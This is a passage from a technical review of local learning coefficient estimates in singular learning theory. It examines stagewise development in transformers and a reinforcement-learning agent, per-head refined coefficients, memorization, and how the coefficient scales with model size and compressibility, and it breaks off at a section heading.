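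This disagreement shows that λ̂ contains information that these Hessian measures lack. As with grokking, it does not prove that λ̂ tracks the volume exponent, because λ̂ and the Hessian measures weight steep and shallow directions differently.

The list-sorting models show that λ̂ can also miss a change. In a model with three heads, one head switched to copy suppression at around step 5,859. The switch did not show up in λ̂, the matrix ranks or the loss on the training distribution. The only sign of it was a lower loss on closely spaced lists. In a model with a vocabulary of 202 tokens, a late reorganization of the heads produced a small drop in the loss but no drop in λ̂.

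Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stages partly by looking at the attention heads. They say that the peaks and troughs of their measures alone would not have separated the period in which the heads overlap. So the network can change without a stage boundary in λ̂, though a boundary is still a good place to look for a change.

### An agent in a grid

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues tested for the staged pattern in reinforcement learning, where training makes a network more likely to choose actions that lead to reward. They replaced the loss with regret, which is how far the average reward falls short of the best possible value. They extended the free energy formula to this setting and predicted that regret would fall in steps while the LLC rose.

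The network has 15 convolutional layers, a type usually used for images, and controls a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese is in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and at a random location in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly and inspect what the mouse does in every state.

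The researchers trained 25 networks and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at six checkpoints in each of three phases. The sampler used a separate step size for each weight, as did the samplers that performed best on deep linear networks.

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
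| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

λ̂ rises rapidly at each transition. The match is more convincing than in the transformers in one respect, because Elliott and colleagues defined the phases by the mouse's behaviour. They measured how far its action probabilities were from those of each ideal strategy, without using λ̂. But they chose the settings that most often produced two transitions. With some other settings, the networks went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

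The rise in λ̂ is also the easier part of the prediction to satisfy, because λ̂ would probably rise even if the volume exponent did not. A mouse that wanders up and left already has high regret, so random changes to the network can't make it much worse, while a mouse that always finds the cheese has more reward to lose.

Within phase 3, λ̂ declines gradually in every run, although the behaviour and the regret hardly change. The amount of reward at stake is nearly constant, so it can't explain the decline. Elliott and colleagues attribute the decline to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same strategy. They did not identify what changes in the weights, but they suggest estimating the LLC separately for individual layers to find out.

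## What do estimates for single attention heads show?

An estimate for a whole network can show that the network has changed, but not which part. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, an earlier post on the list-sorting models, describes a four-head transformer whose λ̂ dropped sharply at around step 5,000, as one head became roughly the negative of the others. Wang and colleagues defined a refined LLC (rLLC) that can be estimated for a single head, and they estimated it for each head of the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found stages.

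### Two refinements

Let v be the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and u all the other weights. The weight-refined LLC keeps u at its trained value u* and lets only v vary. It is the exponent λ(w*; C) in

vol{ v near v* : L(u*, v) − L(u*, v*) < ε } ∝ ε^λ(w*; C),

where vol means volume and C is the component. It measures how exactly the component's weights have to be set if the rest of the network stays as it is.

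The data-refined LLC lets all the weights vary but takes the loss on a chosen dataset q, such as computer code:

vol{ w near w* : L_q(w) − L_q(w*) < ε } ∝ ε^λ(w*; q).

The data-refined coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set for the network to keep its current performance on a data distribution q. Researchers can also restrict the measurement to some of the weights, for example to measure one head on code.

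The estimator is almost the same, except that the sampler updates only the weights in v and computes its gradients and losses on q. However, the second definition assumes that w* is a local minimum of the loss on q, which is doubtful for a network trained on a different mixture of text.

The rLLCs of a network's parts do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. In a network that multiplies its input by w₁w₂, each weight has an rLLC of ½, because changing it alone changes the product. The whole network's LLC is also ½, because a change in one weight can offset a change in the other.

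### Sixteen heads

The model has eight heads in each of its two layers. Wang and colleagues number both from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head of the second layer. To find out what a head does, they replaced its output with its average over the dataset (mean ablation). From 100,000 text samples, they picked the 1,000 tokens whose prediction worsened most.

A program checked whether each of these tokens completed an induction pattern, a pair of brackets or a multigram. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, such as "prevent … from". The program counted quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" as brackets. Wang and colleagues classified each head by the pattern that explained most of its tokens, and looked through the tokens by hand.

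| Type | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | 0:1, 0:4 | – |
| Attends to the current token | 0:5 | – |
| Induction | – | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Multigram, mainly brackets | 0:7 | 1:3, 1:5 |
| Multigram, other | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 |

The labels vary in how well they fit. Brackets explain 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, but only 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7.

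The heads' rLLC curves start out similar and then diverge, and by the end of training their values range from about 20 to 50. Wang and colleagues claim, for layer 1 only, that heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing a bracket, tend to have low values, while heads that store many multigrams have high ones.

Among the multigram heads, the final rLLC correlates strongly with the number of different multigrams, with an r² of 0.78 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 1. However, these correlations are based on five heads in one layer and six in the other. The count also covers only the 1,000 most affected tokens, so it measures how varied a head's most important uses are rather than everything it has stored.

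### Were the head types independent of the curves?

Hoogland and colleagues had already identified this run's induction and previous-token heads from their attention patterns, so those labels can't have been fitted to the rLLC curves. The other labels are also based on behaviour, but the team that estimated the rLLCs assigned them, partly by hand, and labelled the remaining heads "multigram heads".

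Wang and colleagues then checked whether clustering algorithms would recover the types from the curves alone. They joined each head's curve on ordinary text to its curve on code and tried four algorithms. With two clusters in layer 1, three of the four separated the induction heads from the rest, and the fourth grouped the bracket heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. With three clusters in layer 0, only two of the four reproduced the types. They chose the number of clusters by eye, so the match is less impressive than if they had fixed it in advance.

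A better test is whether the clusters carry over to new training runs. Wang and colleagues trained three more models with different random seeds and sorted the new models' heads using the clusters from the first run. The table compares the results with the head types they report for the new runs.

| New run | Layer 0 heads sorted correctly, three clusters | Layer 1 heads sorted correctly, two clusters |
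|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Seed 3 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Seed 4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The curves picked out every induction head in the new models, which is good evidence that these heads develop in a recognizable way. The result for layer 0 is weaker because, in seed 3, four multigram heads ended up in the same cluster as the current-token head.

Wang and colleagues give no averages or standard deviations across seeds, but their plots show similar ranges in all four runs, with the highest curves reaching roughly 60 to 70 in layer 0 and 40 to 50 in layer 1. The mix of head types varies more, as two runs have two induction heads and the other two have only one. Some runs also lack the LM3 stage, in which λ̂ for the whole model falls, although Hoogland and colleagues saw that stage in all five of their runs. The rLLCs of the multigram heads still start to fall after LM2 in all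 four runs.

### Code and ordinary text

Heads 1:6 and 1:7 both do induction, and their rLLCs on ordinary text are nearly identical at the end of training. On code from GitHub, 1:6 has a clearly higher rLLC than 1:7. The multigram heads of layer 1 have lower rLLCs on code than on ordinary text, as expected if the phrases they store are rare in code.

Wang and colleagues predicted from the gap between the induction heads that head 1:6 specializes in the kind of repetition found in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the text where the model's predictions got worse. For 1:6, the examples contained more punctuation and special characters. This supports their prediction, though they judged the difference from examples and did not measure it.

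The rLLC curves on code also suggest that induction head 1:7 forms several thousand steps before 1:6. To check this, the researchers removed one of these heads at a time and measured in-context learning as how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. With either head removed, in-context learning improved at about the time the other head's code curve peaked, which confirmed the timing estimated from the rLLC.

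Code seems to be an especially informative choice of data. Wang and colleagues also estimated data-refined LLCs for the whole network on scientific abstracts, children's stories and several human languages, and those curves mostly looked like the original one shifted up or down.

### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang and colleagues also used the rLLC to find a circuit that nobody had described before. They expected the two-layer model to lose some of the simple multigrams it had stored once it could do more than a one-layer model. To check this, they trained a one-layer transformer and computed the rLLC of heads in the two-layer model, replacing the usual loss with the divergence between the two models' predictions. A head's rLLC for this loss shows how much it still contributes to predictions that a one-layer model could make.

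During LM3, this value began to fall in the multigram heads of layer 0 while it was still rising in those of layer 1. Wang and colleagues suspected that the layer 0 heads were giving up simple multigrams to support the heads above them. Three further checks fit this idea:

- **Ablation at two times.** At step 8,500, removing head 0:7 mostly harmed the prediction of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". At the end of training, it harmed closing brackets, as removing 1:5 did.
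- **Path patching.** The researchers ablated the layer 0 multigram heads only where their output affects 1:5, and left the rest of the network alone. On artificial sentences with a quotation inside parentheses, the loss on the closing marks rose from about the time that the hypothesis predicted. Without nesting, the same change did some harm during LM4 but little by the end.
- **Shared directions.** During LM4, the layer 1 multigram heads increasingly read from the directions that the layer 0 multigram heads write to.

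The path-patching result is the strongest evidence for the circuit, because it tests a particular connection and has a control without nesting. But the experiment removes all five layer 0 multigram heads at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter, and Wang and colleagues report it for one training run. They got the clue to the circuit from the rLLC and tested it with other methods. Hoogland described the work in much the same way in an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, and added that "we still don't fully understand this model".

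### What the sampler does to a head

Each head has about 33,000 weights, so its rLLC could in theory be as high as 16,000. The reported values of 20 to 50 are much lower largely because of the sampler's settings. Wang and colleagues used an nβ of 30, a localization strength γ of 200, and four chains of 200 steps with no burn-in. At that nβ, λ̂ values of 20 and 50 mean that the sampled weight changes raise the loss by an average of 0.67 and 1.67, respectively.

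These increases are large compared with those in the ablation plots, where removing any one head raises the loss by no more than about 0.5. The sampler's changes raise the loss more than removing the head would, probably because a head with scrambled weights adds noise to everything after it. The estimates describe how sensitive the model is to a badly disturbed head, rather than the volume of nearly optimal settings in the definition.

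Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a similar problem in a larger model. With the standard localization, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the localization strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the localization.

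### Do simpler measures separate the heads as well?

As in the grokking experiments, λ̂ is proportional to the trace of the Hessian when the loss is quadratic and the curvatures are small. At these settings, small means well below about 7, and the constant of proportionality is 0.075. Wang and colleagues plot traces of very roughly 100 to 1,000 for the individual heads, which would give λ̂ values of 7.5 to 75. Curvature alone could therefore account for the size of the estimates.

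Wang and colleagues note that rLLC and resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, rank the heads very similarly at the end of training. Hessian trace also gives a similar ranking. Ablation usually takes less compute than estimating the rLLC, so one could use it instead if only the final ranking is needed.

The curves over training differ more. The Hessian trace distinguishes the current-token and previous-token heads in layer 0, but in layer 1 its curve for the induction head 1:6 closely resembles that of a multigram head. On code, the trace is too noisy to interpret. Ablation clearly distinguishes 1:7 and, less clearly, 1:6. Ablation also does better than the rLLC on 0:0, which attends to spaces early in training and only later becomes an ordinary multigram head.

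The rLLC seems to separate the induction heads somewhat better than the alternatives. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues ran the clustering algorithms only on the rLLC curves and judged the other curves by eye. Hoogland told Filan that many other techniques could probably cluster the heads too.

### Later work and larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Pythia-70M, a public language model with 70 million parameters. They compared each head's rLLC on code with its rLLC on ordinary text. One head in layer 2 differed clearly from the others, and its attention pattern showed that it was the model's only previous-token head. The heads in layer 3 formed two groups, which matched the results of a standard test for induction with one exception.

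In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the small model again to study how a head's average rise in loss responds when the data shift slightly, for example towards code. They call this response a susceptibility. It is roughly the rate at which the head's rLLC changes with the data. It can be calculated for a single token in its context, so it gives much finer detail than one curve per dataset.

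The susceptibilities separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. They correlated very little with the effect of ablation on the same tokens, so they seem to provide information that ablation does not. But in layer 1, a single pattern shared by the heads accounts for 99.14% of the variance, so the differences between the heads lie in the remaining 0.86%.

Ji and colleagues provide the most independent test. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 128 heads and 16 MLPs, at 154 checkpoints. They first used only interventions to identify a circuit that matches brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components, so the geometry could not influence their choice of circuit.

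They also changed the loss used in the measurement to the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, and kept the sampled weights inside a region where the predictions barely change. The Hessian of this loss is the Fisher information matrix. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in its trace correlated with changes in how much the model depended on a component (median partial rank correlation 0.51).

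Much of that agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about individual components than the figure suggests. The estimate at a high inverse temperature, which is roughly a count of the constrained directions, was more specific to each component. It tracked changes in causal effect across the components as a group, but not the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

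## Does memorization raise the coefficient outside modular arithmetic?

In the two-layer language model, attention heads that stored many separate phrases had higher LLC estimates than heads that followed a simple rule. This may be because a rule handles many examples with the same weights, while a network has to store each arbitrary fact separately. If storing a fact fixes k more combinations of weights, and the loss rises quadratically when any of them changes, the fact adds k/2 to the LLC. A network that has memorized thousands of unrelated facts should therefore have a much higher LLC than one that applies a rule to equally many examples.

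The LLC is defined for the population loss, but a network that has memorized random labels isn't at a minimum of that loss, because it does badly on new examples. Measuring the LLC on the training loss in effect treats the training set as the whole population.

### Estimates for single training examples

The post *Interpreting Complexity* splits λ̂ into one value per example. The sampler runs on the whole training set as usual, but also records the loss of each example at every step. The value for an example x is

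λ̂(x) = nβ ( E[ℓ(x; w)] − ℓ(x; w*) ),

where ℓ(x; w) is the loss on x alone. The training loss is the average of these losses, so λ̂ for the network is the average of the λ̂(x).

The post's per-sample LLC, λ̂(x), measures how much the loss on x rises under weight changes that keep the loss on the whole dataset low. It is not a volume exponent for x, which would require the sampler to follow the loss on x alone, as it follows the loss on a chosen dataset for the data-refined LLC.

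The main experiment uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with wrong labels on 10% of the training images. A small network with 256 hidden units learned nearly all the wrong labels and still classified new images almost perfectly. The mislabeled images had clearly higher values than the correctly labeled ones, although the post shows this only in a plot. In a second network, trained on correct labels, the highest values mostly belonged to misshapen or ambiguous digits and the lowest to very ordinary ones.

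Each image also has a trace, the list of changes in its loss over 1,000 sampling steps. A linear regression on the traces classified images as mislabeled or normal with an accuracy above 0.95, and 96% of the images it flagged were mislabeled. If 10% of the images in this test were mislabeled too, calling every image normal would give an accuracy of 0.90, and the regression could have missed nearly half of the mislabeled ones.

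All the images share the same weights and sampling run, so differences in weight norm or sampler settings can't explain the gap. Starting loss doesn't seem to explain it either. Mislabeled and normal images had about equally low losses before sampling, and in the network trained on correct labels, an image's starting loss did not correlate with its value.

However, an image's value partly measures how many other examples depend on the same weights, so a high value does not show that the image takes up more parameters. Forgetting one of n examples raises the average loss by only 1/n of the rise in that example's own loss, so the sampler can easily move to weights that forget it. The sampler is less likely to forget an image that resembles thousands of others, because a change that raises the loss on that image raises the loss on the others too. The post gives much the same explanation.

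This also limits how much memorization can add to λ̂. Suppose a network has memorized 6,000 of its 60,000 training examples, and forgetting one raises the loss on that example by 5. At the theoretical temperature, the memorized examples can add at most about 2,700 to λ̂, however many weights store them. With nβ = 30, a common choice for larger networks, they can add at most 15.

Another post, *Memorization-generalization in practice*, argues that singular learning theory has traditionally used a temperature just above the scale of memorization. The estimate would then describe the least efficient mechanism that is still more efficient than memorizing, and memorization might contribute little to it.

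*Interpreting Complexity* includes a sweep over temperatures. At high temperature, the estimate for the mislabeled images rose throughout training, while the estimate for normal images stayed about the same. The post is inconsistent about whether a high temperature lets the sampler disrupt more of the network or less, so the sweep is hard to use as a test of this argument.

The traces of mislabeled images also formed their own cluster. Traces that rise and stay high look alike even if their fluctuations are unrelated, so the cluster doesn't necessarily mean that the network stores these images in the same place. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, 2025) uses the covariance of two examples' losses, which subtracts each example's average loss. This covariance could show more directly whether memorized examples depend on weights that other examples don't use.

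### Memorized text in a language model

*Interpreting Complexity* also describes a GPT-Neo language model that learned simple children's stories and a few planted sentences, each a trigger phrase followed by an unusual ending. Of the eleven texts the post lists, the four planted sentences have values from 270 to 364, and the seven ordinary stories have values from 170 to 217.

The gap is wide, but three of the four planted sentences end in a repeated nonsense word, a string of binary digits or an encoded string. Such text could score high because its tokens are rare, whether or not the model has memorized it. The fourth sentence is in ordinary English and has the lowest value, though it is still well above the values for the stories. A fairer test would include equally strange sentences that the model had never seen.

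The starting losses also raise doubts about how well the model had memorized the planted sentences. Memorized text should have a low loss, at least on the part that the model has memorized, but these losses range from 4.9 to 10.1. If they are averages per token, the highest is close to the 10.8 that the model would get by guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

### Storing tasks or inferring them

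The regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained got a new hidden vector in every sequence, so it had nothing to memorize. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, changed this by drawing the hidden vectors from a fixed list of M. Each vector, or task, consists of eight numbers, and each sequence contains 16 examples of one task. The transformer can predict in two ways:

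- **The general solution** is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden vector from the examples in the sequence and shrinks the estimate towards zero. It works equally well on new tasks.
- **The memorizing solution** stores all M tasks. It gives each stored task t a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the sum of squared errors that t makes on the examples so far and σ² = 0.125 is the noise variance. It then predicts with the weighted average of the tasks.

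For any finite M, the memorizing solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. Its advantage shrinks as M grows, because a larger set of random tasks better approximates the distribution they are drawn from. Storing more tasks should also raise the LLC. By a simple count, eight numbers per task at ½ each would add 4M.

Carroll and colleagues combine these two trends with the free energy formula, treating training time as loosely analogous to the number of examples n, to make a prediction for each range of M. They compare these predictions with 24 transformers of 2.65 million parameters trained for 150,000 steps.

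| Number of tasks | Loss of memorizing solution | LLC of memorizing solution | Predicted course of training | Where they saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower | Lower | Straight to memorizing | M up to 4 |
| Intermediate | Lower | Higher | General first, then memorizing | M = 16 to 128 |
| High | Slightly lower | Much higher | General throughout | M = 362 and above |

They tracked the change by testing each transformer on new tasks. In the intermediate range, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the transformer specialized. The turning point came later with more tasks, at step 2,570 for M = 16 and step 14,700 for M = 128. Between the ranges in the table, the pattern was only partial.

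The LLC estimates partly fit the explanation. For the networks that ended up memorizing, λ̂ started below the value for the general solution, rose with the number of tasks M, and crossed that value at about the M where the general solution began to appear temporarily. But λ̂ stopped rising above M = 32, although the transformers kept memorizing up to M = 128. Carroll and colleagues call the plateau surprising and suggest that these networks only partly approximate the memorizing solution.

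The sampler may contribute to the plateau. At the nβ of 30 used here, a perturbed network that always predicts zero would give a λ̂ of no more than about 240, because its squared error is only about 8 above the noise. The simple count of 4M is 256 at 64 tasks and 512 at 128. The sampler could return 512 only if the perturbed networks did much worse than predicting zero.

The estimates at low M are also the least reliable. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every network and found that the chains for fully trained low-M networks had not quite settled. If the sampled loss was still climbing, these estimates are too low and the rise with M looks steeper than it is. The drift was small in most chains they checked. At 22 of 25 checkpoints, the early and late parts of the chain differed by less than 2%.

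The comparison also relies on a substitute for the general solution. Carroll and colleagues could not measure that solution at intermediate M, where it appears only temporarily during training, so they used networks trained with many or unlimited tasks. The free energy formula compares two solutions under the same loss, and with few tasks the general solution may not be a local minimum of that loss.

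They therefore also estimated λ̂ during training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it spiked at about the time the network shifted from the general solution to the memorizing one. For larger values, the spike was weak or absent. In those cases, the shift happened close to a late decline in λ̂ that affected all the networks, and this decline may have hidden the spike.

The theory also fails to explain why memorization stops at high M. With enough data, a Bayesian learner should end up with the more accurate solution, but the networks with 362 or more tasks never left the general one. Too little training is an unlikely explanation, since the network with M = 256 began to leave the general solution at about step 30,000, long before training ended. Limited capacity may play a part, because smaller transformers stopped memorizing at slightly lower M. Three smaller architectures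 gave similar results overall, but the main results come from a single random seed.

The LLC changes in the opposite direction from grokking. The trade-off that Carroll and colleagues describe covers only transitions that raise the LLC. They say that explaining a fall in the LLC at equal loss would require the smaller terms of the free energy formula.

### Random labels and poisoned networks

There is little direct evidence from networks trained on random labels. The 2023 hackathon team measured networks trained on random answer tables instead of modular addition, but no one appears to have published a comparison of λ̂ under true and random labels for image classifiers or language models. The only LLC-type measurements on text planted for memorization appear to be those on the eleven GPT-Neo texts.

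Training on random labels would not be a pure case of memorizing separate facts either. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points out that regularities in the images still influence learning when the labels are random, and that examples can compete for space in the weights. It also reports that networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels differ substantially on new images. Different runs may therefore have different LLCs, and the number of labels need not equal the number of constraints.

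There is more evidence on the volume itself, rather than the exponent with which it shrinks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, moved the weights of a trained network in random directions until its predictions differed from the original ones by a fixed amount. They used these distances to estimate the probability that a random initialization would land in the region where predictions differ by less than that amount.

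One experiment compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned classifier generalized worse and ended in a smaller region. For about the first 30,000 steps, however, its region was larger, apparently because the extra objective slowed its learning, so a comparison at an early checkpoint would have given the opposite result.

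A smaller volume does not imply a higher LLC. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the permitted difference in predictions, the volume scaled roughly as in a regular model, with an exponent of d/2. If both classifiers have the same exponent, their volumes differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect the LLC. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their choice of cost function or their Gaussian prior hides the flat directions.

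Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, show that a small volume isn't specific to memorization. They trained networks on a small set of images plus mislabeled ones, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on the original set stayed below 0.1. Adding mislabeled images equal to about 3% of the original set was usually enough to shrink the region noticeably.

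But adding correctly labelled images also shrank it, and those networks generalized much better. Mislabeled images shrank it more, so memorization may still have a larger effect than learning from real data. If λ̂ behaves similarly, a fair comparison has to hold the amount of training data fixed. Fan and colleagues describe grokking on modular arithmetic as a steady move from a flat minimum to a sharp one, although λ̂ falls during grokking.

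### Loss, weight norm and distance from a minimum

Networks that memorize often differ from networks that generalize in other ways that can change λ̂. They may have larger weights, or may not be close to a minimum when training stops. Their training loss may also differ, which affects how much the loss can rise.

The linear network with two weights shows how weight norm affects the estimate. The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (4, ¼), and λ is ½ at both points. If its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature across the valley is 4 at the first point and about 32 at the second. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the settings used for single attention heads, λ̂ would be about 0.19 at the first point and 0.41 at the second, so the estimate more than doubles although the network has memorized nothing new.

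With a weaker pull towards the trained weights (γ = 0.01, the value Carroll and colleagues used), this difference disappears and λ̂ is close to ½ at both points. But a weaker pull also makes the estimate more sensitive to any slope left by unfinished training. By Cai's formula for a linear loss, a gradient of length 0.01 would lower λ̂ by 9 at γ = 0.01 but by less than 0.001 at γ = 200. Curvature would limit this effect in a real network, but the settings that correct for large weights still make unfinished training a bigger problem.

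Cai estimates λ from the variance of the sampled losses, which avoids subtracting the starting loss. In Cai's toy tests, the sampled losses include a hidden constant, which doesn't affect their variance. A slope in the loss still causes an error, which for a linear loss is the same size as before but positive.

The studies control for different things:

| Study | Starting loss | Weight norm | Distance from a minimum |
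|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting Complexity* | Checked for each example | Same network | Same network, but single examples need not be at a minimum |
| Carroll and colleagues | Differs between solutions | Not matched | Trained to convergence, except at M = 182 and 256 |
| Scherlis and Belrose | Cost starts at zero | Affects the result, because the prior favours small weights | Every network is a minimum of the cost |
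| Fan and colleagues | Same loss threshold | Random changes scaled to the weights | Loss only has to be below the threshold |

A more direct test would be to train the same architecture on the same images with either true or random labels, and compare the networks at equal training loss. Replacing the loss with the divergence from each network's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did for language models, would put every network at an exact minimum of the new loss. Repeating the estimates at several temperatures and localization strengths would show whether any difference persists when the sampler stays closer to the trained weights.

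## How does the coefficient change with model size?

A larger network can store more, but it does not necessarily have a higher LLC (λ). In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters doubles λ. In a degenerate network, extra parameters can raise λ by less than they would in a regular model, leave it unchanged or lower it.

### Depth in linear networks

An extra layer gives a deep linear network (DLN) more ways to compute the same matrix but doesn't let it compute anything new. Lau and colleagues used Aoyagi's formula to calculate the exact λ of many random DLNs with 2 to 800 hidden layers. They drew the layer widths between 100 and 2,000, and the rank of the target between zero and the narrowest width. λ fell as the networks got deeper, although the number of parameters rose.

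Part of this fall comes from how the layer widths were drawn. The narrowest of three random widths averages about 575, and the narrowest of 801 averages about 102. The deeper networks therefore had targets of lower rank on average, and a lower rank can itself reduce λ when a network has more than one weight matrix. To isolate the effect of depth, we can apply the formula to networks whose layers all have width 100.

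| Weight matrices | Parameters | λ at rank 0 | λ at rank 50 | λ at rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2,750 | 4,437.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2,525 | 4,387.5 | 5,000 |

At a fixed width, depth can at most halve λ, and it has no effect when the target has full rank. Both results are for λ at the most degenerate minima. Other minima can have a higher LLC, as the tests on DLNs showed, so a deep network's LLC also depends on which minimum training finds.

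### Width in three-layer networks

Yuki Kurumadani's *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* bounds the coefficient for networks with N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs. If H* hidden units are enough to compute the target, each of them adds (M + N)/2 to the bound, half the number of its weights. The remaining H − H* units usually add less.

Kurumadani compares the surplus units' contribution to shopping on a budget:

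- The budget is the number of their input weights, N(H − H*).
- The most items one may buy is the number of their output weights, M(H − H*).
- The prices are the orders of the activation function's nonzero derivatives at zero. For tanh, these are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
- The stock at price k is M times the number of different products of k inputs, with repeats allowed.

One buys the cheapest items first, and fractions of an item are allowed. The surplus units add half the number of items bought.

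For example, in a tanh network with one input, one output and a target that is always zero, all the hidden units are surplus. With 100 units, the bound on the coefficient is half the number of consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, that add up to 100. There are ten (1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100), so the bound is 5. For networks with a single input, the bound agrees with the exact value from earlier work.

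| Hidden units | Weights | λ of a regular model | λ of the tanh network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 5 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 | 10 |

Here λ grows only as the square root of the width, but these values apply where all the surplus weights are zero. If only the output weights are zero, and the input weights are nonzero and differ in size, each unit can change the output in its own way and adds ½ to λ, so 100 units give a λ of 50 instead of 5. λ therefore grows linearly with the width, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports for quadratic networks.

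With several inputs, the bound can be higher than the exact value. For a linear network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units, 100 outputs and a target of zero, the bound is 5,000 and the exact value is 3,750, as in the table for DLNs. The result also requires a smooth activation function, such as tanh or swish, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

### Estimates in small models

Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs and outputs, for 20 hidden widths r from 1 to 100. If the product of the trained weight matrices has rank r, the exact value is λ = 100r − r²/2. The network has 200r weights, so the ratio of λ to the number of weights falls from about 1/2 at r = 1 to 1/4 at r = 100. Lakkapragada fitted a quadratic curve to the estimates, the form the theory predicts.

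In the same project, the estimates for polynomial regression were below their theoretical values. Lakkapragada attributes this to the limited range of inputs. But a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients, so a limited range alone doesn't create degeneracy. Sampler error seems a more likely cause.

For a transformer, there is no exact value to compare the estimate with. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with 3,355,016 parameters, the same design that Hoogland and colleagues used. They trained it with ten random seeds, on about 5 billion tokens each, and computed λ̂ once at the end of each run. Each estimate used 20 chains of 200 draws, a step size of 0.001 and a localization strength γ of 100.

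The ten estimates were close together, and Lau and colleagues describe them as a small fraction of the number of parameters. They plot the distribution but don't give a mean or standard deviation in the text. The agreement between seeds shows that the measurement is repeatable at these settings.

The small ratio of λ̂ to parameter count is much less informative, because the sampler's temperature almost guarantees it. If Lau and colleagues scaled the loss as Hoogland and colleagues did, λ̂ has the same practical upper limit of about 185, which is less than 0.006% of the parameter count. A smaller network, an MNIST classifier with 1.9 million parameters, had a λ̂ of about 1,000, but its nβ of about 5,450 allows much higher values.

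### Compression as a second measure

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether λ̂ predicts how far one can compress larger models. The idea is that if many nearby weights work almost equally well, one can store the weights less precisely.

A two-part code sends a description of a model, then the data encoded with that model. If the model class contains the true distribution, some two-part code provably exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n for n examples. A lower coefficient λ therefore means a shorter description of the model.

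They then give a less formal argument about quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. If neighbouring values are a distance h apart, each possible setting of d weights represents a cell of volume h^d. For the rise in loss to stay below ε, the cell should be no larger than the low-loss region, whose volume scales as ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

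A cell can have the same volume as the region and still not fit inside it. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, then λ = ½ and the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But w₁ has to be within √ε of its best value, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits. A method that uses the same spacing for every weight also uses ½ log₂(1/ε) bits for w₂, although w₂ needs none.

The experiments used nine Pythia language models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues took checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones, where the original training seemed unstable. For each checkpoint, they looked for the strongest compression that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Other thresholds gave curves of similar shape.

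| Compression method | Relation to λ̂ during training |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | The number of values needed rises linearly over part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | The number of values needed rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorization, which drops the smallest components of weight matrices | The share of parameters needed mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
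| Noise proportional to each weight | The model mostly tolerates less noise as λ̂ rises |
| Equal noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison |

The weights change in size during training, which may complicate the relation with equal noise. The rounding method also failed at step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million parameters.

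### How strong is the correlation?

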